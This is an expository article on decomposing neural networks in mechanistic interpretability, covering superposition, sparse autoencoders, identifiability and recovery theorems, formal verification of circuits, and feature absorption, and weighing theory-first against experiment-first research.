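# Theory First or Experiment First in Research on Decomposing Neural Networks

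## Decomposition methods, recovery guarantees and the two research strategies

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, and nobody designs what those weights do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of finding out into three steps, which are to decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. If the decomposition yields the wrong parts, the other two steps are of little use, and researchers disagree about how to guard against that. Some want proof that a decomposition method recovers the right parts, while others would rather build methods, see how they perform, and let theory follow.

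### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called activations, that vary with the input. The network computes each list from the previous one using its weights, which stay fixed after training. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, researchers call the entries neurons. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A list of 512 neuron activations is a point in a 512-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron.

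Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one thing, which makes them inconvenient parts for decomposing a network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, carry information between layers in a running sum called the residual stream. Rotating all the axes of this sum and adjusting the weights that write to it and read from it would leave the network's computation unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single axis to mean anything.

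Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in the space of activations. A direction may lie along one axis or combine hundreds. Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, but admitted that it was slightly circular and warned against settling on a definition too early. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, adds the requirement that a feature causally affect the network's behaviour. The choice of definition matters for proofs, because a theorem about recovering the true features has to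 state what makes them true. The usual way is to assume that a fixed list of directions generated the data, but this assumption may not fit the network.

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions can have at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. When directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in the features it overlaps with. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

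Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy network that compressed five features into two dimensions and then restored them. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 shows up at strength 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) in a reading of its neighbour. Readings along the two more distant directions are negative, and ReLU sets them to zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also describes a middle regime in the same toy model, where some features overlap and the network drops others altogether.

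Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a single on-off neuron must help predict four equally likely, mutually exclusive outcomes. If it fires for one outcome only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Evidence from 2026 has since reopened the case for the neuron basis.

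### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition holds, the number of features exceeds the number of dimensions, and older techniques such as principal component analysis, which can return at most one direction per dimension, cannot list them all. Researchers turned instead to dictionary learning: find a long list of directions, the dictionary, such that a few of them at a time suffice to rebuild any activation. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the large one. For an activation vector *x*, the version that Bricken and colleagues used computes

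$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

and training adjusts all of its parameters to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset *b_d* from the activations, takes one weighted sum of the result for each dictionary entry, and adds a bias *b_e*. ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The result is the code *f(x)*, which records how strongly each entry is active. The decoder multiplies each direction *d_i* by its value in the code and adds everything up to give the reconstruction *x̂*.

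In the objective, the squared distance between *x* and *x̂* is the reconstruction error, which keeps the dictionary faithful to the data. The other term, the sum of the code's entries, penalises activity and so pushes most entries to zero. The number λ sets how much accuracy the SAE trades for sparsity. Counting the non-zero entries would express the aim better, but small adjustments don't change the count, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The directions must have length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving every code and doubling every direction, without becoming any sparser. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of each code.

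Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They had first tried several classical dictionary-learning algorithms, and chose the SAE partly because it scales to that much data. They also looked for a single number they could use to judge whether the SAE was working, but found nothing satisfactory. The objective depends only on the activations, not on what the large network does with them next.

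### Why good reconstruction does not fix the directions

The reconstruction term of the objective cannot identify the true dictionary by itself, as an example in two dimensions shows. Suppose that a network has two features, along the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that codes may be negative, for simplicity. A rival dictionary has the same axes turned by 45 degrees, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The true dictionary gives the activation (3, 1) the code (3, 1), and the rival gives it the code (2.83, −1.41). Multiplying the rival directions by 2.83 and −1.41 and adding the results also returns (3, 1), apart from rounding. Reconstruction error is likewise zero for every other activation and every other angle of rotation.

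Whether anything else can favour one depends on how the data are distributed. Suppose that the strengths of the two features follow independent Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions with variance 1. The density of the data at a point is then

$$p(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is round. After a turn of 45 degrees the codes are again two independent Gaussians with variance 1, so both dictionaries predict identical data. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, a tutorial on an older technique for unmixing signals, use this case to explain why the technique must exclude Gaussian sources: a round density contains no information about directions, however much data one collects. The sparsity penalty does not help either, since the average sum of absolute codes is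 the same at every angle.

Now suppose the data consist of four equally likely points, (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that exactly one feature is active at a time. These points, which Hyvärinen and Oja use to show that uncorrelated variables need not be independent, also form a minimal sparse dataset. The correlations are still zero at every angle, but the codes identify the true dictionary, which encodes (1, 0) with a single entry of size 1, whereas the rival needs two entries of size 0.71.

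| Data | Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Average sum of absolute codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | true axes | 0 | 1.60 |
| Gaussian | turned by 45° | 0 | 1.60 |
| Four sparse points | true axes | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four sparse points | turned by 45° | 0 | 1.41 |

For a rotation by an angle θ, the sum on the sparse data is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which reaches its minimum of 1 only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Sparsity therefore determines the directions up to order and sign. Properties other than exclusivity can also make sources recoverable. Forré (2026) proves in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that independent sources with suitable non-Gaussian distributions are determined up to order, scale, sign and shift.

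The example is easy for the method because it has no more directions than dimensions. If the dictionary also has a third entry along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), the sparsest code for the activation (1, 1) uses only the diagonal and has a penalty of 1.41, while a code that uses both axes has a penalty of 2. If the network had activated both axis features, the penalty would select the wrong description, even though the reconstruction error would be zero. The sparsity penalty chooses between dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, but it chooses correctly only if the network's features are as sparse as the method assumes.

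### Three things that a guarantee may cover

Claims that a method "recovers the true features" conflate three propositions, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Mathematicians usually prove identifiability, which means that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one decomposition, up to trivial changes such as reordering. In the example, the four sparse points have this property and the Gaussian cloud does not. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Statistical identifiability means that every optimal solution of the training problem gives the same representation. Structural identifiability means that this representation also matches a hidden cause of the data. Researchers can look for signs of statistical identifiability by measuring run-to-run stability, that is, by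 training twice and comparing the results. They cannot check structural identifiability directly on a real network, because nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. At least one of the two runs must be wrong if they disagree, and both may still be wrong in the same way if they agree.

A unique best solution is of little use if training does not reach it. Identifiability concerns the best solutions given unlimited data, whereas a training run starts from random values, sees a finite sample and can stop at a different solution. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a near-identifiability result and redesigns the SAE to fit its conditions. On synthetic data with planted directions, independent runs of the most expressive version agreed almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between matched directions. On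 the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average was 0.797, slightly below the 0.813 of an ordinary TopK SAE, although the new version reconstructed the activations better. The paper concludes that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation. That is plausible, but the real data may also lie outside the range where the theorem guarantees close agreement. The guarantee requires a small reconstruction error, and the error was 0.148 on the real activations against 0.001 on the synthetic data.

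Even a decomposition that is unique, and that training reliably finds, may describe something the network does not use. For example, an activation can contain a well-defined direction that no later layer uses. Bricken and colleagues raised this concern about the classical algorithms they decided against. Exact sparse recovery is computationally hard in general, so a powerful enough algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot, whereas an SAE resembles the network's own layers and should have similar limits. Sharkey and colleagues go further, objecting that SAEs split the activations that a network's mechanisms work on rather than the mechanisms themselves. One response is parameter decomposition, which splits the weights. Another is a condition on the network's computation that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) adds to its definition of identifiability. Passing a feature through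 one layer must give something that the same dictionary can still express.

For individual features, Barez and colleagues recommend interventions that test whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. No proof of uniqueness can replace these experiments. However, a feature can pass all three tests while a different dictionary contains another feature that passes equally well, so the question of identifiability remains.

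### Theory-first and empirics-first

Researchers who follow a theory-first strategy start by developing methods that they can prove will recover the right parts of a network under stated assumptions. Those who follow an empirics-first strategy build and improve methods based on how well the methods perform, and use theory where it helps. Most research falls somewhere between the two.

The SAE is an example. Its design follows from a principle, since superposition implies sparse codes and a dictionary with more entries than dimensions, but Bricken and colleagues did not prove that it recovers a network's features and judged it by examining what it found. Other researchers later noticed the anomaly that two SAEs trained on the same data could give different results, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello arrived at their theorem by trying to explain and fix this. Their proof also came after the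 method, since the basic SAE design they analysed had been in wide use for years.

The argument for putting theory first starts from the rotation problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that features can be interpretable without being unique or identifiable, so finding interpretable features does not show that the network is built from them. A guarantee states the conditions under which that conclusion follows, regardless of model size or computing budget, and can save researchers from searching for those conditions by experiment. A position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), reports that prominent SAE studies assume, without saying so, that they have found the network's true directions and not an arbitrary rotation of them. Nelson, Karaletsos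 and Locatello call identifiability a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses such as oversight. They argue that if two runs yield different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. Both could be partial, but then researchers should not present either run's dictionary as the full list of parts. In deep learning theory, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also supports this strategy, proposing that theorists formalise the core assumptions of interpretability and treat its findings as phenomena to explain.

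The best argument for putting experiment first is that theorems need assumptions, and nobody yet knows which assumptions real networks satisfy. Some of the evidence for this comes from theorists. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues note that one well-known identifiability result rests on a condition that researchers cannot check without access to the true generating factors. Researchers also have not settled what a feature is, so a proof may concern the wrong object. They learn what the right object is by building methods and looking at what those methods find. Sharkey and colleagues, whose review has authors from many laboratories, say that current decomposition methods lack firm foundations and want firmer ones. But they add that progress is possible without foundations and that even confused concepts can be useful in practice.

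Researchers who hold the empirics-first view have widely different goals. Barez and colleagues contrast the "pragmatic" programme of Neel Nanda and colleagues, who choose measurable proxy tasks and use whatever method does best on them, with the "ambitious" programme of Leo Gao, who wants a complete account of how a network works. Gao also pursues this goal empirically rather than by proving theorems first. His plan is to start with loose metrics of explanation quality, improve methods until they score well, and then tighten the metrics.

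The two strategies differ most in how they generalize from tested cases to untested ones. Joshi and colleagues do not dispute that methods without guarantees have produced useful results. But they argue that stated assumptions can show where a method's success will carry over, which success on a proxy task does not show by itself. They also acknowledge that the practical question is then whether the assumptions hold where people deploy the method, which researchers have to measure.

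## What the recovery theorems prove and what they assume

Recovery theorems for sparse codes come from signal processing, where engineers often know the dictionary in advance and only have to find the code. An SAE has to learn both, which is harder. But the main difficulty arises even when the dictionary is known, because two different sparse codes can produce the same activation.

### When the dictionary is known

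Suppose that every direction *d_i* in the dictionary has length one. The mutual coherence μ of the dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |\langle d_i, d_j \rangle| .$$

If a code with *k* active entries produces an activation, and

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

then no other code with *k* or fewer active entries produces the same activation.

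The proof is short. Suppose that two different codes, each with at most *k* active entries, did produce the same activation. Their difference *w* has at most 2*k* non-zero entries, and the directions weighted by *w* add up to zero. Let *w_j* be the largest entry of *w* in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with *d_j* shows that the other terms must cancel *w_j*, so

$$|w_j| \le \mu \sum_{i \neq j} |w_i| \le \mu (2k-1) |w_j| .$$

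Dividing by |*w_j*| gives 1 ≤ μ(2*k* − 1), which contradicts the condition on *k*.

For example, a dictionary made of two axes and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) has a coherence of 0.71, so the condition covers only codes with a single active entry. If the network built the activation (1, 1) from both axes, the condition does not cover it, and minimizing the sparsity penalty wrongly selects the diagonal.

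The condition is also strict at realistic sizes. For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, geometry puts a floor under the coherence:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{65{,}536 - 4{,}096}{4{,}096 \times 65{,}535}} \approx 0.0151 .$$

Even a dictionary that reached this floor would have a guarantee for at most 33 active entries. A single pair of directions 60 degrees apart raises μ to 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active entry. Trained dictionaries can have a much higher μ. In their work on identifiable SAEs, Nelson and colleagues cite earlier findings that SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, whose absolute similarity is close to 1.

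A dictionary that fails the coherence condition may still allow recovery. Nelson and colleagues generated synthetic data from a random dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active entries. For any dictionary of that size, the condition can guarantee recovery with at most 15 active entries, yet their best SAE found almost the same directions in every run. The condition is pessimistic because it treats all overlaps as if they were as large as the largest one and added up in the worst way.

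The restricted isometry property concerns whole groups of directions instead of pairs. A dictionary *D* has this property at level δ, for codes with *k* active entries, if every such code *z* satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 .$$

This means the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. If the property holds for 2*k* active entries with δ below 1, codes with *k* active entries are unique, because two such codes differ in at most 2*k* entries and the left-hand inequality prevents *D* from mapping a non-zero difference to zero.

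Random dictionaries have this property with high probability if the space has enough dimensions. Verifying it directly for a trained dictionary would mean checking every group of directions. A dictionary of 4,096 directions contains about 10^96 groups of 40, so nobody can verify the more generous condition this way.

### When the dictionary is unknown

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, considered dictionaries with exactly as many directions as dimensions, which rules out superposition. They assumed that the active entries in each code, and their strengths, are random. Under that assumption, a moderate number of samples determines both the dictionary and the codes, and they gave an efficient algorithm that finds them if the codes are sparse enough.

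*When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data From Subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2015) allows more directions than dimensions. It assumes that different sparse codes always give different activations, and that the data include enough varied samples of the different combinations of directions. Under these assumptions, any dictionary of the same size that perfectly reconstructs all the data with equally sparse codes is the true one, up to order and scale. The theorem applies to any algorithm that finds such a dictionary, but it does not provide an algorithm. The number of samples in its bounds grows with the number of combinations, which is enormous for an SAE.

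Both results fix the size of the dictionary, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, remove this restriction. They assume that a dictionary of *M* directions, satisfying a restricted isometry condition, exactly produces every activation from at most *K* active features. They also assume that the inputs include every combination of *K* features, with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that any other dictionary that exactly produces the activations needs at least *K* active entries, and that one with fewer than *M* directions needs at least 2*K* for some input.

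They illustrate this with a vocabulary that has a single word for a tree beside a sidewalk. The word saves space as long as the two occur together. But describing a tree on its own requires a second word to remove the sidewalk, which cancels the saving.

These theorems establish structural identifiability, but they assume that a sparse source exists and that the dictionary reproduces the data without error. Researchers can measure the error, which is never zero for SAEs trained on real activations, but cannot inspect the source. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that atomic features exist, and add that a reader might see such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate.

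### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Classical dictionary learning searches for the sparsest code, but an SAE's encoder computes the code in a single pass, and it can get the code wrong even if the directions are right.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives simple examples in which the true feature directions are an optimal solution for an SAE. The examples assume that each hidden feature is absent with the same probability *S*, independently of the others, and that the network compresses the features into fewer dimensions. They also assume that the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons, as they do in toy models of superposition. The SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its encoder and decoder share their weights.

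In one example, the second and third features point in opposite directions along the same dimension. The features' true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the encoder outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the first feature appears to be the strongest when it is the weakest. The reconstruction is still perfect, because compression left only the difference between 1.0 and 0.8 in the activation. No encoder could recover the two original strengths from that difference.

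In another example, three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come out as 0.3, 0 and 0. This error is partly due to the one-pass encoder, which misses the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) that would have reproduced the activation exactly.

These errors disappear as *S* approaches 1, because almost every input then has at most one active feature. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the optimal SAE recovers the true strengths, and that the solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many entries as there are features. This is an identifiability result, so it does not show whether training finds the solution. Researchers cannot check its conditions directly, because they concern the hidden features, but the conditions look unrealistic. SAEs commonly use dozens of active entries per activation, far from the limit of one. The proof also requires that no two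 directions have a positive overlap, and a space of *n* dimensions can hold at most 2*n* such directions. The theorem therefore covers at most 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions, but researchers use superposition to explain much larger numbers.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, go further and prove that a training procedure recovers the true features. They model each activation as a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths. They also assume that the feature directions are nearly perpendicular and that any two features rarely occur together. Under these conditions the features are identifiable even if their number is unknown, except that another dictionary may split one feature into several.

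The co-occurrence condition is the most doubtful. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be far below 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of features. For 65,536 features, 1/√*n* is about 0.4%. In simulations with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as the share approached 1/√*n*, so the threshold matters in practice and not only in the proof. But ordinary concepts violate the condition. A text about jazz is also about music, and Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features from a single large SAE.

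Chen and colleagues replace the sparsity penalty with a rule that adjusts each SAE neuron's bias until the neuron is active on a chosen fraction of inputs. Their theorem covers a simplified version of this training procedure, with fixed biases, random true directions and outputs so small that the neurons do not influence each other. After a constant number of steps, every true feature has a neuron closely aligned with it, but the proof requires a very wide SAE. If three equally strong features are active at a time and each neuron is active on 1% of inputs, it requires roughly a million neurons per feature. In simulations, about three per feature were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction between neurons, which the proof leaves out and which makes neurons less likely to learn a feature that another neuron has already learned.

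They ran the full version, which has several groups of neurons with different target fractions, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. With little tuning, it balanced sparsity and reconstruction about as well as the TopK SAE, and its most prominent features were more consistent across three runs. However, the ordinary SAE with a sparsity penalty, for which the paper offers no guarantee, was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. The theory did help with the design, because it predicts that a neuron tends to learn features whose frequency is close to its own target, which explains why groups with different targets are useful. But the experiment gives no evidence that the method with the proof recovers features more reliably than the best method without one.

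### The identifiable sparse autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues make no assumptions about a hidden source. They ask only whether independent training runs agree on both the dictionary and the codes.

Nelson and colleagues first prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For example, a dictionary might contain two perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two more in the same plane, (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) has the code (1, 1) in the first pair and (0.75, 0.75) in the second. Both codes use two entries, and both are exact apart from rounding. Nelson and colleagues build a larger dictionary on this pattern and show that for every encoder, another encoder meets the same error bound with different active entries. The result covers only this specially constructed dictionary, so it proves that codes can disagree when dictionaries agree, but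 only retraining experiments can show how often this happens in practice.

To find out when codes do agree, they relax the restricted isometry property. Their version applies only to groups of directions that actually occur together: take any two inputs, collect the entries that are active for either, and the dictionary must roughly preserve the length of codes on that set. For a set *S* of directions, they measure the departure from this ideal by a quantity that works out to

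$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \neq j \in S} \langle d_i, d_j \rangle^2 ,$$

the total squared overlap of a direction with the others in the set, averaged over the set. It is cheap to estimate from samples, so they can also use it as a penalty during training. The theorem depends on the worst set and not on the average, so a low value is encouraging without being a certificate.

The theorem also requires the codes to be rich and diverse. For each dictionary entry, some pair of inputs must share that entry and no other, which rules out entries that always occur together. Inputs with the same active entries must also vary in all *k* directions.

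The proof then matches the two SAEs piece by piece. The directions active for an input span a flat patch of the activation space. If both SAEs reconstruct well, each patch of one must lie close to a patch of the other. Where two patches of the first SAE share a single direction, the corresponding patches of the second also share exactly one, and the two shared directions must nearly coincide. Doing this for every direction matches the dictionaries, and the agreement of the codes follows. The distance between matched directions is at most 2ρ, where

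$$\rho = \left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right) \frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2} .$$

Here ε is the largest reconstruction error on any input, δ is the level of the relaxed isometry property, and ζ measures how diverse the codes are. The theorem applies only if ρ is at most ¼√(1 − δ).

This requirement is very strict even in the best case, where δ is zero and the inequality becomes ε ≤ ζ/(24√*k*). The diversity ζ cannot exceed the length of the codes, which is roughly the length of the activation. With 40 active entries, the error must stay below about 1% of the activation's length on every input. Nelson and colleagues scale activations to length one, so their squared errors of 0.148 on Pythia-160M and 0.001 on synthetic data mean typical errors of about 38% and 3%. Neither run meets the theorem's requirement,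 so the near-perfect agreement on synthetic data is evidence that recovery can succeed well outside the proved range.

The theory led Nelson and colleagues to change three things in the TopK SAE. They allow negative codes, an idea from earlier work, so that one entry can represent two opposite directions. They also add the overlap penalty and replace the one-pass encoder with five rounds of correction. The table gives the results on two real networks, Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. Code overlap is the number of entries active in both of two runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the dictionaries.

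| SAE | Pythia: error | Pythia: similarity of directions | Pythia: code overlap | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| with negative codes | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| and overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| and five-round encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

No version beats TopK in both reconstruction and code overlap on either network. On Pythia, allowing negative codes improved stability the most. The overlap penalty, which comes most directly from the theorem, raised code overlap on DINOv2 but lowered it on Pythia. The new encoder gave the best reconstruction but the least stable codes. By the theorem, lower error should improve stability if everything else stays the same, so something else must have changed.

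Results were much better on synthetic data with random true directions. Negative codes raised the similarity of directions from 0.606 to 0.935, but two runs still shared only 49% of their active entries. A slower classical solver reached 91% with the same dictionaries, so the bottleneck was the one-pass encoder. The five-round encoder raised the overlap to 99.7%. Theory guided this diagnosis, but the fix did not carry over to real activations.

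The gains in stability also did not lead to better results on standard tests. On Pythia, all four versions identified known concepts about equally well, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909. TopK did best at removing spurious correlations, and the version with the five-round encoder disturbed the language model's predictions least.

After the paper was accepted, its authors formalised the proofs in Lean with the help of GPT-6 Astra and found that their original diversity assumption was too weak. The condition had to hold for inputs that share active entries in both SAEs at once, not just in one. They strengthened the assumption and repaired the proof. Lean checks the bounds on dictionaries and codes, but not the step that derives the required batches of varied inputs from the new assumption.

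The theorem concerns identifiability between runs. It applies to any two SAEs that achieve the required error, whether or not they are optimal, but it does not prove that training achieves that error. Its conditions are easier to check than those of the earlier theorems because they concern a trained SAE's own codes and errors. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that such an SAE finds a true source of the data, or that the agreement holds on other data.

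### Testing the consequences of a theory

Researchers who cannot check a theory's assumptions can still test their consequences, as Peng and colleagues do. Their central theorem guarantees that an SAE too small to hold all the features still recovers the most common ones, provided that no feature always accompanies another, the number of active entries is right, and the training loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. A larger SAE should recover the same features and more. A further theorem extends this to hierarchies, where a narrow feature always occurs with a broad one. The directions are then no longer unique, but the SAE can still detect when each feature is active.

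This gives three predictions, which they tested on two embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector) with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 entries. First, features of small SAEs should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in all five larger sizes. Second, SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Third, large SAEs should recover both broad and narrow features. Average recovery was best at the two largest sizes for every level of three known hierarchies.

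The third result is the most informative because it goes against a common view that features keep splitting as SAEs grow. A feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the SAE grew and then recovered, as the theory predicts. This decline did not occur when the smaller SAEs had as many active entries as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active entries causes much of the splitting.

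The other two tests are less severe. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it predicts that some features will persist but not how many. If the frequency of features is inversely proportional to the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the SAE's size, far more slowly than in simulations. Features count as matching at a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between them. In thousands of dimensions, such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance, but it does not show that two SAEs found the same direction. The results make the theory more credible, but they do not establish that atomic features exist, and they do not address whether a network uses the features in its computation.

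### Guarantees about what a network computes

Another line of work proves statements about a particular trained network without relying on hidden features. It uses neural network verification software, which computes bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in a continuous region.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) studies circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing all other components at constant values and checking whether the output stays nearly the same on sampled inputs. The paper instead joins the network and the circuit into one larger network and bounds the difference between their outputs over whole regions. Its algorithm removes components one at a time as long as this bound holds.

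They tested the method on small image classifiers, using individual neurons or convolutional filters as components. Circuits from the sampling method stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits stayed within it in all cases and were only slightly larger, for example 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. But each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for sampling.

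This guarantee concerns the network's behaviour, and the software checks it instead of assuming it. It does not make the circuit unique. In a toy example by Hadad and colleagues, a network outputs its second input bit. One faithful circuit is a single component that copies this bit. Another is a pair of different components, where one copies the first bit and the other computes whether the two bits differ. Combining their outputs gives the second bit. The pair needs both components, so both circuits are minimal in a reasonable sense, but they describe different mechanisms.

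*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verification to the SAEs of language models. For each layer, it computes an upper bound on the difference between an SAE's reconstruction and the original activation. This bound holds for all points in a region around the activations of similar sentences. Searching for bad cases gives a lower bound on the largest difference. In GPT-2 both bounds grow in later layers, so loose estimates alone don't explain the difference. Small changes of wording could also replace many of an SAE's most active features. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that interpretability is impossible.

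Training an SAE with the verifier's bound in the objective reduced the certified gap by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2 and the number of active entries by 81%. Yet the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would survive rewording. GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the mildest rewordings, so the SAE may not be the cause.

The theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires a worst-case error bound of this kind, which an average error cannot provide. But Ladner and Althoff construct the region at each layer from sampled activations, because the verifier cannot yet propagate all possible inputs through the whole model. A small gap also shows only that the SAE as a whole is a good substitute for the activation, not that its individual features are meaningful.

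### What a guarantee is worth if its assumptions may be false

Joshi and colleagues argue that identifiability is useful even where it does not lead to a single true answer, because researchers can use it to work out which explanations their evidence cannot separate. They describe a variant of the SAE that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If sentiment and topic change independently across the pairs, the method provably recovers both, but if they always change together, it recovers only the mixture. A researcher who knows the theorem can anticipate this and collect different pairs before finding that an intervention on "sentiment" also changes the topic. Joshi and colleagues also expect a shared vocabulary to make claims easier to compare across papers.

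The obvious objection is that a theorem that assumes one source of data has no bearing on a network whose data come from another. If features occur in hierarchies, a proof that requires them to rarely co-occur does not apply at all, and the method may do well or badly for reasons that the proof leaves out. The experiments support this objection. SAEs recovered synthetic features in conditions that the theorems don't cover, and changes that the theory recommends had mixed effects on real activations.

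This objection is strongest against theorems whose conditions concern hidden features, such as the number active at once or how often they coincide. It is weaker where researchers can measure the conditions on the trained SAE or verify the result on the network itself, but they must still meet the conditions. For an SAE with 40 active entries, the theorem of Nelson and colleagues would require reducing the typical error on Pythia-160M from 38% to about 1%, and keeping it there on every input. Anyone who wants this guarantee for a real language model therefore needs much better SAEs first. No theorem explains how to build them, and researchers have so far improved SAEs mostly by experiment.

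## Controlled tests: planted features, repeated training and random networks

Researchers can generate artificial activations from features they chose and check whether an SAE recovers them, which they cannot do with a language model because its true features are unknown. They can also train the same SAE twice and compare the results, or apply it to a network with random weights and see whether it still appears to find features. These experiments don't require a recovery theorem, and most take little compute.

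### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, planted four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four dictionary entries. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE learned a mixture of the two directions for the rare feature, and its entry for the common feature did not activate whenever the rare one was present. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

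Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser, like the diagonal entry in the two-dimensional example. Suppose a network has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". If the entry for "short" points along the diagonal between the two directions, it can represent both features by itself. This doesn't affect other inputs, because "short" always starts with S. In this setup, the researchers prove that absorption lowers the SAE's training loss, so better optimisation would not prevent it.

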